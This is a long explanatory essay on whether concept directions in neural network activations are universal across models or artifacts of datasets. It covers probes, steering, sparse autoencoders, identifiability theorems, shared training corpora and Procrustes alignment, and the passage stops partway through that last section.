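# What evidence would show that a concept representation is universal rather than a dataset artifact

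## Concept directions, probes and the idea that models share them

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to producing an output. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what these numbers represent, often find that a concept lines up with a direction in the space of activations. For example, true sentences may lie further along one direction than false ones, and favourable reviews further along another than hostile ones. When a similar direction turns up in a second dataset, language or model, all of them may share one representation of the concept. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that if models do share such structure, techniques developed on one model, including those for changing its behaviour, might carry over to others.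 But the similarity can also come from the way someone wrote the sentences, assigned the labels or collected the training text. It is then an artifact of the data, and a tool that relies on it may fail when the data change.

### Activations and the residual stream

Much of this work is on transformer-based large language models. These models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector at a given layer and token position is the model's representation of the input at that point, and the numbers in it are called activations. Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones, so the end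 of a sentence is a natural place to look for information about the whole sentence.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vectors at a token position as a residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

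The residual stream has no preferred set of axes. If you rotated it, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the 212th number in one model's vector to correspond to the 212th number in another's. Two models could encode truth identically, up to a rotation, and their truth directions could still look unrelated.

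### Two ways to compute a concept direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied truth in LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta. They wrote simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and recorded the activations at the punctuation mark that ends each one. The simplest recipe for a direction takes the average activation vector of the true statements, μ⁺, and the average for the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

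θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new statement's score is the dot product of its activation vector with θ.

The other common recipe is a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a label from activations. A logistic-regression probe computes

p(true) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The points where p is exactly one half form a flat boundary between the classes, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. This is the sense in which *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the term "truth direction": the normal vector of a plane that separates true from false.

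The two recipes can give different results. Suppose an invented model has activation vectors with two entries and is given six statements about cities. If a statement is true, its vector shifts 3 units to the right. The city's fame shifts the vector diagonally, along (1, 1), whether or not the statement is true.

| Statement | Activations (x, y) | Score along the difference of means (x) | Score along the logistic-regression weights (x − y) |
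|---|---|---|---|
| False, obscure city | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0 |
| False, middling city | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| False, famous city | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| True, obscure city | (1, −2) | 1 | 3 |
| True, middling city | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| True, famous city | (5, 2) | 5 | 3 |

The true statements average (3, 0) and the false ones (0, 0), so the difference of means is (3, 0), exactly the direction in which truth moves a statement. (The table divides it by 3, which leaves the ranking unchanged.) When a plane can separate the classes perfectly, the weights of logistic regression converge on the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which here is (1, −1), 45 degrees from the difference of means. Fame cancels out along (1, −1) but still affects scores along the difference of means, where the false statement about a famous city outscores the true one about an obscure city. Marks and Tegmark prove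 that, with unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ, where θ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the classes.

AUROC, a standard measure of such a ranking, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table holds nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The difference of means ranks the true statement higher in eight of them, for an AUROC of 0.89, and the logistic-regression weights do so in all nine, for an AUROC of 1. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that false statements tend to rank above true ones. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where the researcher puts the threshold between "true" and "false".

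### Steering, patching and sparse autoencoders

The direction that classifies statements better is not always the better one for changing the model's behaviour. Steering means adding a vector, the steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its output. In the invented model, the average false statement is at (0, 0), and adding (3, 0) moves it to the average true statement. Adding (1.5, −1.5) raises the logistic-regression score by the same 3 points but moves it to where a true statement about a much less famous city would lie.

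Marks and Tegmark found a gap of this kind in a real model. They computed directions from the city statements and added them to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B as it judged false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13. Yet the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore have different directions, so anyone who compares directions between two models has to compute them the same way in both.

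Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting a chosen part, such as one layer's output, with the saved values. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten part carries information about the landmark. Repeating this layer by layer shows where that information is. A positive result concerns only what differs between the two prompts, so patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate information about the prompt's language instead. The result also holds only for the kinds of prompt tested.

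Probes and patching both start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, and the motive for it is that single neurons are often hard to interpret. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for instance, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the version that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, used, the encoder computes the strength of each feature i as

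fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector as the sum of fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Their autoencoders had 24,576 features for vectors of 768 entries. A penalty during training keeps most of the features at zero for any given input, which tends to make each one respond to something recognisable. Someone still has to look at the inputs that activate a feature and decide what it stands for.

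### Where the idea of universality came from

*Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013) reports an early result. The researchers trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text, so that words with similar neighbours had similar vectors. They plotted the vectors for the numbers one to five and a handful of animals in each language, and the arrangements looked much alike after they rotated the plots by hand. They then fitted a matrix W to map English vectors xᵢ to the Spanish vectors zᵢ of their translations, minimising the sum of ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖² over the 5,000 most frequent words, and tested it on the next 1,000. The right translation was among the five nearest Spanish words 75% of the time. The abstract's figure of almost 90% applies only to the roughly half of the words whose mapped vector was close to some Spanish word.

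Mikolov and colleagues attribute the similarity to concepts that all common languages share because they are grounded in the real world, such as a cat being an animal smaller than a dog. They may be right, but the experiment does not rule out that the similarity comes from the training data. Both large corpora came from Google News, and two news collections that cover similar topics in similar proportions could also produce similar arrangements.

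In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers on the same data with the same architecture, varying only the random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. They then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each also had some that the others lacked. Groups of units often covered the same small subspace in two networks while the individual units within it differed, which is a reason to compare directions and subspaces instead of neurons.

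Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the word "universality" to the field in *Zoom In*, as one of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Here a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, and a circuit is a set of features with the weights that connect them. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was a few low-level visual features, such as curve detectors, that they had seen in several architectures. They also warned that a high correlation between units in two networks does not prove that the units detect the same thing, and this warning applies to most later work. For example, detectors for fur texture and for dogs' bodies would correlate strongly across ordinary photographs, even though they are different features.

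Wang and colleagues tested the claim in language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture, then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature that correlated with it best. The average correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.73 for two Pythia models with different random initializations and less than 0.2 for a random baseline. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly. However, both models were trained on the same corpus with the same tokenization, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the corpus.

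*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious version of this idea. It proposes that neural networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" (such as images and text) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". This model would represent the joint probability distribution over the events in the world that produce the data. In this picture, images and captions are projections of the same events, as the shadows in Plato's cave are projections of real objects.

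They gave three reasons to expect convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations can serve a large number of tasks than a small number. As models train on more data and more tasks, the set of workable solutions shrinks.
- **Capacity.** If an optimal representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Two small models may each settle for a different approximation.
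- **Bias to simple solutions.** Large networks could in principle fit the same data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

Huh and colleagues also analysed an idealised case in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event, and a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best solution makes the dot product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. One-to-one observations leave these probabilities unchanged, so a network trained only on images and one trained only on text arrive at the same dot products. The argument does not hold when an observation loses information. Huh and colleagues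 give the counterexample that no image fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

In their measurements, better language models agreed more closely with vision models about which items in a set of captioned Wikipedia images were nearest neighbours, but the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. They left open whether this score reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment. Later work has narrowed the claim. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, find shared coarse categories without fine-grained convergence, and Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenge the original measurements on technical grounds. The hypothesis also concerns the overall arrangement of inputs, so even if it holds in full, a particular direction found with one dataset may not be the shared representation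 of truth.

### One good probe, two explanations

A truth probe that scores 95% on statements about cities and 95% on statements about Spanish words may be detecting truth, or it may be detecting a feature of how both datasets were written. One obvious candidate is the probability of the text, since a true statement like "The city of Paris is in France" is also a very likely string. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, and got 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish ones. A probe that detected only likely text would therefore do well on both datasets.

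Philosophers call the general difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to sentences that are both true and likely, we cannot tell from its responses alone whether it represents truth, likelihood or the disjunction "true or likely". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures of the kind used to support the Platonic hypothesis cannot resolve the problem. A second dataset cannot resolve it either if its true sentences are also the likely ones.

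Datasets in which likely text is often false help distinguish a representation of truth from one of text probability. Negated statements are one example. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. For negated statements, the correlation between truth and probability falls to −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on text with no factual content, in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. This probe was accurate on the Spanish statements without negation but worse than chance on datasets where likely text tends to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so the models encode something relevant to truth beyond the likelihood of the text. However, the statements were simple and uncontroversial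 by design, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

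## What "universal" and "artifact" mean

Marks and Tegmark's truth probes worked on negated statements, where a detector of likely text would have failed. This result counts against one artifact, but it does not make the truth direction universal. "Universal" means little unless we specify what the direction is universal across. The same direction might appear in ten models that differ only in their random starting weights, but in no model trained on a different corpus. It might also separate true from false claims about cities in every model, but fail on arithmetic in all of them.

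### The four parts of a universality claim

A universality claim is testable once it specifies a range, a class of allowed transformations, a grain and a role.

The range is the set of cases the claim covers: datasets, languages, random seeds, architectures, training corpora, or modalities such as text and images. Evidence that a claim holds across one of these does not show that it holds across the others. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, found that language models converge on similar subspaces of their activations when they work on the same benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly orthogonal, though they partly overlapped when the benchmarks made similar cognitive demands. The claim that language models share a representation for answering questions therefore holds across models on one benchmark, but not across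 benchmarks.

Two models need not share the same axes, so a claim of universality has to specify which transformations can be used to align them. The strictest claim allows no transformation, so the two models' activations must match number by number. A looser claim allows a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles and is a natural choice for models that differ only in their random seed. An even looser claim allows any invertible linear map, which can also stretch and shear. For example, if the directions for truth and sentiment are at right angles in one model and 30 degrees apart in another, an invertible linear map can match both directions at once but a rotation cannot.

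For any two directions, some rotation maps one to the other, so the claim that two truth directions match up to a rotation would hold even if one of them were random. The claim is informative only if the same rotation must match many pairs of directions, or if researchers fit the rotation on unrelated inputs before testing it on the truth directions.

The claim becomes empty if nonlinear maps are unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some nonlinear map aligns any algorithm perfectly with any deep network. In its experiments, alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and the fitted maps also worked on unseen test data. Anyone who allows nonlinear maps therefore has to limit their complexity too.

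The grain is how fine a distinction the models must share. Koepke and colleagues found that coarse categories match between images and text but fine ones do not, which supports a universality claim at the coarse grain and refutes it at the fine grain. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) has a smaller example, with classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The clusters for trucks and automobiles stay neighbours from one model to the next, but the overall order of the clusters differs.

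The role is what the representation does in the model. A weak claim is that a linear probe can decode the concept from the representation. A stronger claim is that the model uses the representation to produce its output, and testing this requires an intervention such as steering or patching. Marks and Tegmark's two truth directions classified about equally well but differed widely in steering, so the stronger claim applies mainly to one of them.

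A full claim of universality specifies more than researchers usually do. For example, a researcher might claim that for any two language models trained mostly on English web text, a single linear map, fitted on unrelated sentences, takes the direction that separates true from false statements of simple fact in one model to a direction that also separates them in the other. The claim might add that adding either direction to its own model's activations changes that model's answers. An experiment could refute each part of this claim separately.

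### Four kinds of artifact

Two representations can also match for reasons unrelated to the concept. A researcher would have to change something different to expose each reason.

An artifact of the test inputs comes from the choice of examples, as when the true statements are also the likely ones. New inputs that separate truth from likelihood expose the problem. Overall similarity scores also depend on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* examines how the similarity between vision models changes with the images used to measure it. The pattern of which models resemble which carried over from one dataset to another better for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, than for image classifiers or models of images and text. A finding that model A is closer to B than to C may therefore hold only for the images used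 in the comparison.

An artifact of the labels can remain when the inputs change. Suppose a team wants to find a direction for harmful requests and labels a request harmful if a certain chatbot refused it. Probes in five other models all predict the labels, and the five directions match. The models may share a representation of harm, or they may share only a representation of what this chatbot refuses, including the harmless requests it refuses by mistake. Collecting more requests and labelling them the same way would repeat the error. To distinguish the two possibilities, the team would have to relabel the original requests by a standard that doesn't depend on the chatbot's refusals.

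The similarity measure itself can create or hide agreement between networks. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows how it can hide agreement. Many studies use representational similarity analysis, which computes how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two sets of similarities. Duplicate units can change the result. Suppose a network has two units, and three inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third input has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the other two. Replacing the first unit with nine copies, and dividing their outgoing weights by nine, leaves the network's output unchanged, but the third input now has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the first and 0.32 with the second. Yamins and Nayebi prove that such differences, which are irrelevant to the task, can completely dominate the comparison. Centered kernel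 alignment (CKA), also a common score, has the same weakness.

The opposite error also occurs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) used linear regression to predict one small network's hidden activations from another's, a common test of whether two systems process information similarly. The score depended less on whether the two networks computed the same function than on how much information the first network's activations retained. A network that kept information irrelevant to its own task could predict the activations of networks that did something else.

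The last kind is an artifact of a shared training corpus. The agreement between the models is real, so changing the inputs, labels or measure will not remove it. But the models agree because they learned from the same text, and a model trained on different text might not agree with them. Only a comparison between models with different training data can reveal this, and such comparisons are rare because training a large model is expensive.

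### Identical outputs imply linearly related representations

The allowed transformations need not be a matter of taste. For one layer of a language model, a theorem settles them.

At its last layer, a model turns an input x into a vector f(x) with m entries. It also holds a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z)),

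where the sum runs over all tokens z. Many image classifiers have the same form, with class labels in place of tokens. Suppose two such models, with the same m, assign exactly the same probabilities to every token after every input. They may differ in architecture and in everything before the last layer.

The theorem needs one more assumption, called diversity: the vectors f(x) span all m dimensions, and so do the differences g(y) − g(y₀) between the unembeddings and that of some reference token y₀. In other words, the model leaves no dimension of its last layer idle. It is enough that one of the two models meets this condition. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, restate the theorem, which Roeder and colleagues published in 2021: the two models have equal output distributions if and only if an invertible matrix A relates their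 representations,

f₁(x) = A f₂(x),

with a matching relation between the unembeddings.

The main step of the proof is short. Dividing p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x) cancels the sum in the denominator, so

log[p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Because the two models assign equal probabilities, the right-hand side is the same for both. Diversity in the first model guarantees m tokens whose differences g₁(y) − g₁(y₀) are linearly independent. These differences form the columns of a matrix L₁, and the second model's differences for the same tokens form the columns of L₂. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x) for every input, and multiplying by the inverse of L₁ᵀ gives f₁(x) = Af₂(x), where A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ. Because the vectors f₁(x) span all m dimensions, A must have full rank and is therefore invertible.

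The theorem implies that every linear probe on one model has an exact counterpart on the other. If the weights w detect a concept in the first model, then Aᵀw gives the same score on every input in the second, since w·Af₂(x) = (Aᵀw)·f₂(x). But A can change angles, so the theorem doesn't support claims such as "truth and sentiment are perpendicular in all models". The two kinds of concept direction also transform differently. A difference of means θ₂ in the second model becomes Aθ₂ in the first, but probe weights w₂ become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w₂. The two formulas agree only if A is a rotation or reflection, or acts like one on the direction in question. A researcher who fits A on activations and then applies it to a logistic-regression direction will generally get the wrong vector.

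Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed both the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models have the same number of dimensions. Without them, the linear relation holds only within the part of the space that affects the output. In a model with three-dimensional activations whose unembeddings differ along only two dimensions, the third can take any value. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with a given output distribution or in none of them. One such property is that a linear boundary separates texts for which the most likely answer to "Is the text written in English?" is "yes" from those for which it is "no".

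This form of universality is proven, but only for the last layer of models with identical outputs. Independently trained models almost never have identical outputs, and most work on concept directions uses the middle layers. The proof also doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because if the direction in the first model tracks likely text rather than truth, so does its counterpart in the second.

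### Similar outputs are not enough

Whether models with nearly identical outputs have nearly linearly related representations depends on how the difference between outputs is measured. The usual measure of the gap between two output distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p₁(y) log[p₁(y)/p₂(y)], averaged over inputs. Standard training minimises this divergence, up to a constant, between the data and the model. Nielsen and colleagues' earlier paper, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proves that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map brings their representations close together.

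The construction permutes the unembeddings, as an invented example with four labels in two dimensions shows. Each label's unembedding is a vector of length 1, and inputs with that label lie 10 units from the origin in the same direction. The second model is identical to the first except that "dog" and "car" have swapped positions.

| Label | Activations in model 1 | Activations in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
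| Cat | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 10) | (−10, 0) |
| Car | (−10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Truck | (0, −10) | (0, −10) |

Both models give the correct label a probability of 99.99% on every input, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.00045. Yet no linear map takes one arrangement to the other. It would have to keep (10, 0) fixed and send (−10, 0) to (0, 10), but linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors. Moving the inputs further out brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing the arrangement.

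In model 1, the sum of the two numbers is positive for cats and dogs and negative for cars and trucks, so a linear probe for "animal" classifies them perfectly. In model 2, the animals lie at opposite ends of the horizontal axis and the vehicles at opposite ends of the vertical one, so no straight line separates them and "animal" is not linearly decodable. The two models' predictions are still practically the same, because they differ in probabilities close to zero, which KL divergence gives almost no weight. Given a cat, model 1 puts "dog" at about 1 in 22,000 and "car" at about 1 in 500 million, and model 2 swaps these two probabilities.

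Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a different distance. The logits are the dot products f(x)·g(y), before conversion to probabilities, and the logit distance is the root mean square of the difference between two models' logit vectors. In the example it is 14.1, which is large. They prove that a small logit distance guarantees representations close to a linear map of each other, and that concepts linearly decodable in one model are then linearly decodable in the other. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the bound includes a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/100,000, so the factor is at least 53 million and the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

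The gap appears in distillation experiments, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained one student to minimise the KL divergence and another to minimise a variant of the logit distance, using SUB, an image dataset with labelled attributes. The attributes stayed linearly separable in the logit-distance student but not in the KL student, where linear probes for them had very low accuracy. So a linear probe may fail to find a teacher's concept in a student, even when the student learned directly from the teacher and matches its answers.

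### One function, many hidden layers

Hidden layers allow even more freedom. Braun and colleagues analysed the simplest network with a hidden layer, which computes W₂W₁x from an input x. The hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ transforms the hidden representation without changing the output. The hidden layer can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task, provided W₂ cancels it. Together, these freedoms mean that the hidden representations of the training inputs can be arranged in almost any way. Braun and colleagues took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that still solve the task perfectly but make the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant.

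Braun and colleagues call such solutions task-agnostic, because the similarities between inputs depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. In a task-specific solution, the training data fix those similarities, and the representation is unique up to a rotation or reflection. Real networks often have hidden layers that mirror the structure of their task, so something must favour task-specific solutions. Of the three explanations they considered, only robustness to noise in the weights works. Good performance on new data doesn't explain it, since task-agnostic solutions can generalise just as well, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Noise in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activations, and noise in W₁ is multiplied by W₂, so the expected error grows with the size of the activations and of W₂. Minimising that error leaves only task-specific solutions.

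Simulations with a nonlinear network gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In other runs they added neurons with no outgoing weights, duplicated neurons or rescaled them, none of which changes the network's output. All three changes made the network more sensitive to weight noise, though duplication had the smallest effect. None of them raised the test error when there was no noise.

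Good performance is therefore no evidence of a shared representation. If two models do share one, the cause is a further pressure, such as training methods that favour small weights. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that ordinary training can supply this pressure in networks made of many linear layers. The proof covers training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights on small random batches of data. Two of these networks, with different widths, depths and training data, end up with the same representation up to a rotation at every pair of layers. Most equally good solutions lack this property, so it comes from the training process and not from the task. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment in which two deep linear networks became aligned in this way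 after learning from randomly transformed versions of MNIST. That paper leaves nonlinear networks to future work, and Ziyin and Chuang note at least six ways to break the result even in the linear case.

### The case for convergence on hard tasks

Yamins and Nayebi make the most general theoretical case for expecting alignment. They start from contravariance, an idea Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so any two solutions are likely to be similar.

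Their theorems distinguish two kinds of alignment. Weak alignment means that an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant offset, converts one network's representation into the other's. Strong alignment means that individual units match one to one, up to rescaling. The first result is that weak alignment implies strong alignment for hard tasks. In a layer of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, each unit puts a kink in the network's function where its input crosses zero. An affine map can neither remove a kink nor move it to a different set of inputs. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU step, their kinks must therefore coincide, and the units that cause them must match.

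The argument applies only to units the task uses, meaning those whose input crosses zero on some of the data and whose output affects the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi define a task's difficulty at a given layer as the smallest number of used units a network of that design needs to reach a given error. The share of matching units is then at least this number divided by the layer's width. If a task needs at least 600 used units and the layer has 1,000 units, at least 60% of the layer's units match.

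A second result, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering", extends the alignment to earlier layers. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and contain no redundant units, their earlier layers also align, one after another, working backwards. This holds for all weights except a set that a random choice has zero probability of hitting. Transformers are a partial exception because their residual streams align only weakly, with no match between individual axes, although the units inside the layers that write to the stream can match one to one. The theory therefore supports the claim that residual-stream directions match up to an affine map, but not that they match up to a rotation.

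The counterexamples don't contradict the earlier results, because each violates one of the theory's conditions. Networks with idle or duplicated neurons are not minimal. The two models in the cat-and-dog example are not weakly aligned at the output, since no affine map relates their logits, so zippering cannot start. The disagreement is about how closely real networks meet the conditions. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use a good share of their units, because predictions keep improving as model size, data and computing power increase together. They also point to experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which recurrent networks trained on harder tasks developed more similar dynamics, even as their weights became more different. But nobody has measured how close to minimal large networks are, which would take experiments such as pruning units or retraining at restricted widths.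 It is also unknown whether training steers networks towards the exceptional weights for which zippering fails.

A more important limit for universality is that the theorems concern two solutions to the same task, and predicting the next word of one corpus is a different task from predicting the next word of another. Yamins and Nayebi make this distinction, describing the Platonic hypothesis as a claim about different tasks in a common world, for which they would expect much lower alignment and for which no comparable proof exists. If the shared task is to predict a particular body of web text, contravariance would push models toward similar representations of that text's peculiarities as well as of the world.

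### Shared training data as a rival explanation

Large models learn from overlapping scrapes of the internet, so it is hard to know how much of their similarity comes from the overlap. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained models with different amounts of overlap in their training data or their task, then measured the similarity of their representations with CKA and other scores. Both kinds of overlap were associated with higher similarity, and combining them had the strongest effect.

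A later version of the work, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by Vu, Li and colleagues, states the result more cautiously. It covers small classifiers, diffusion models (which generate images) and large language models, and finds "clear evidence" in image and text classification but weaker trends in language generation. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, also transferred more easily between vision models with more similar representations.

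Given these results, the shared corpus is a rival explanation for matching representations and no longer just a theoretical worry. If two language models have matching truth directions and were trained on mostly the same web pages, a shared concept would produce the match, but so might the shared pages. The match alone does not favour either explanation. Much of the evidence for universality has this weakness, including Mikolov and colleagues' word vectors and Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with Mamba. To separate the explanations, a study needs to compare models with less overlap in their training data and check whether the match weakens.

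The weaker trend for language generation may mean that shared documents matter less there, which would favour the view that models converge for other reasons. It may also mean that varying the overlap did not change the data very much. If a researcher splits one web scrape at random, the halves share no documents, but they cover the same topics in the same proportions and repeat the same misconceptions in the same stock phrases. Two models trained on these halves have effectively the same corpus. An experiment that varies only the number of shared documents will therefore tend to underestimate how much the corpus contributes.

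### Hard cases

With these definitions, "universal" and "artifact" are not opposites, and some findings are both or neither.

Suppose all current models represent a concept in the same way because they all learned from the same web text. The concept is universal across models trained on such text, and the corpus is the reason. If the range is instead "any capable model", the same finding is an artifact of the corpus. Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis could object that this distinction is artificial, since the text is a record of the world and models that learn the text thereby learn the world. That is plausible where the text is accurate, so the informative cases are those where it is wrong. If every model's truth direction places a popular misconception among the true statements, their shared representation matches the corpus rather than the facts. If they all place it among the false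 statements despite its popularity, the corpus explanation is weaker.

A second case is a concept that is present in every model but not used by any of them. Marconato and colleagues' result shows that this is possible at the last layer, where a dimension that the unembeddings don't use could encode truth perfectly without affecting any prediction. The neurons without outgoing weights in Braun and colleagues' experiments are a hidden-layer example. Such a concept is universal if the role is "decodable", but not if it is "used". Because the concept does not affect the outputs, the need to produce similar outputs cannot explain why it recurs. It may recur because some properties of a text, such as its length or the presence of the word "not", are easy to recover from almost any transformation of the text, trained or otherwise. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often predict brain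 recordings well above chance. If a probe works as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one, its success is not evidence that the trained model has learned the concept.

The third case is a concept that is real but specific to a domain. A model might have one direction for the truth of statements about geography and another, at right angles to it, for the truth of arithmetic. A probe trained on geography would then fail on arithmetic even if it had found a real concept rather than an artifact of the geography sentences. The geography direction could recur in every model, survive any rewording of the statements and drive the models' answers about places. It would be universal across models and wordings but not across subjects, much as Kim and Lee's subspaces recur across models but not across benchmarks. A failure to transfer therefore has at least two possible causes, a bad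 probe or a narrow concept, and testing on a third subject does not separate them. Testing on new geography statements can separate them if the new wording breaks the patterns of the old statements, because only a probe that relied on those patterns will fail.

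## Procrustes alignment

Testing whether two models share a representation up to a rotation requires finding that rotation, which Procrustes alignment computes from paired examples. Both models receive the same n inputs, or one receives translations of the other's inputs, and the researcher records each model's d-dimensional activation vector for each input. The first model's vectors form the rows of a matrix X, and the second model's vectors form the rows of Y in the same order.

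### Finding the best rotation

The goal is the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖²,

the sum of squared distances between each mapped vector and its partner, under the condition WᵀW = I. Only rotations and reflections meet this condition, and mathematicians call such matrices orthogonal. Expanding the square gives

‖XW‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation does not change lengths, so ‖XW‖² equals ‖X‖² for every allowed W. Only the last term depends on W, and the best W is the one that makes tr(WᵀXᵀY) as large as possible.

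The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σᵢ that are never negative. Moving a factor from the end of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so

tr(WᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = Σ zᵢᵢσᵢ, where Z = VᵀWᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every zᵢᵢ equals 1. Then Z is the identity matrix, which means that

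W = UVᵀ.

Schönemann published this solution in 1966. The squared error that remains is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσᵢ.

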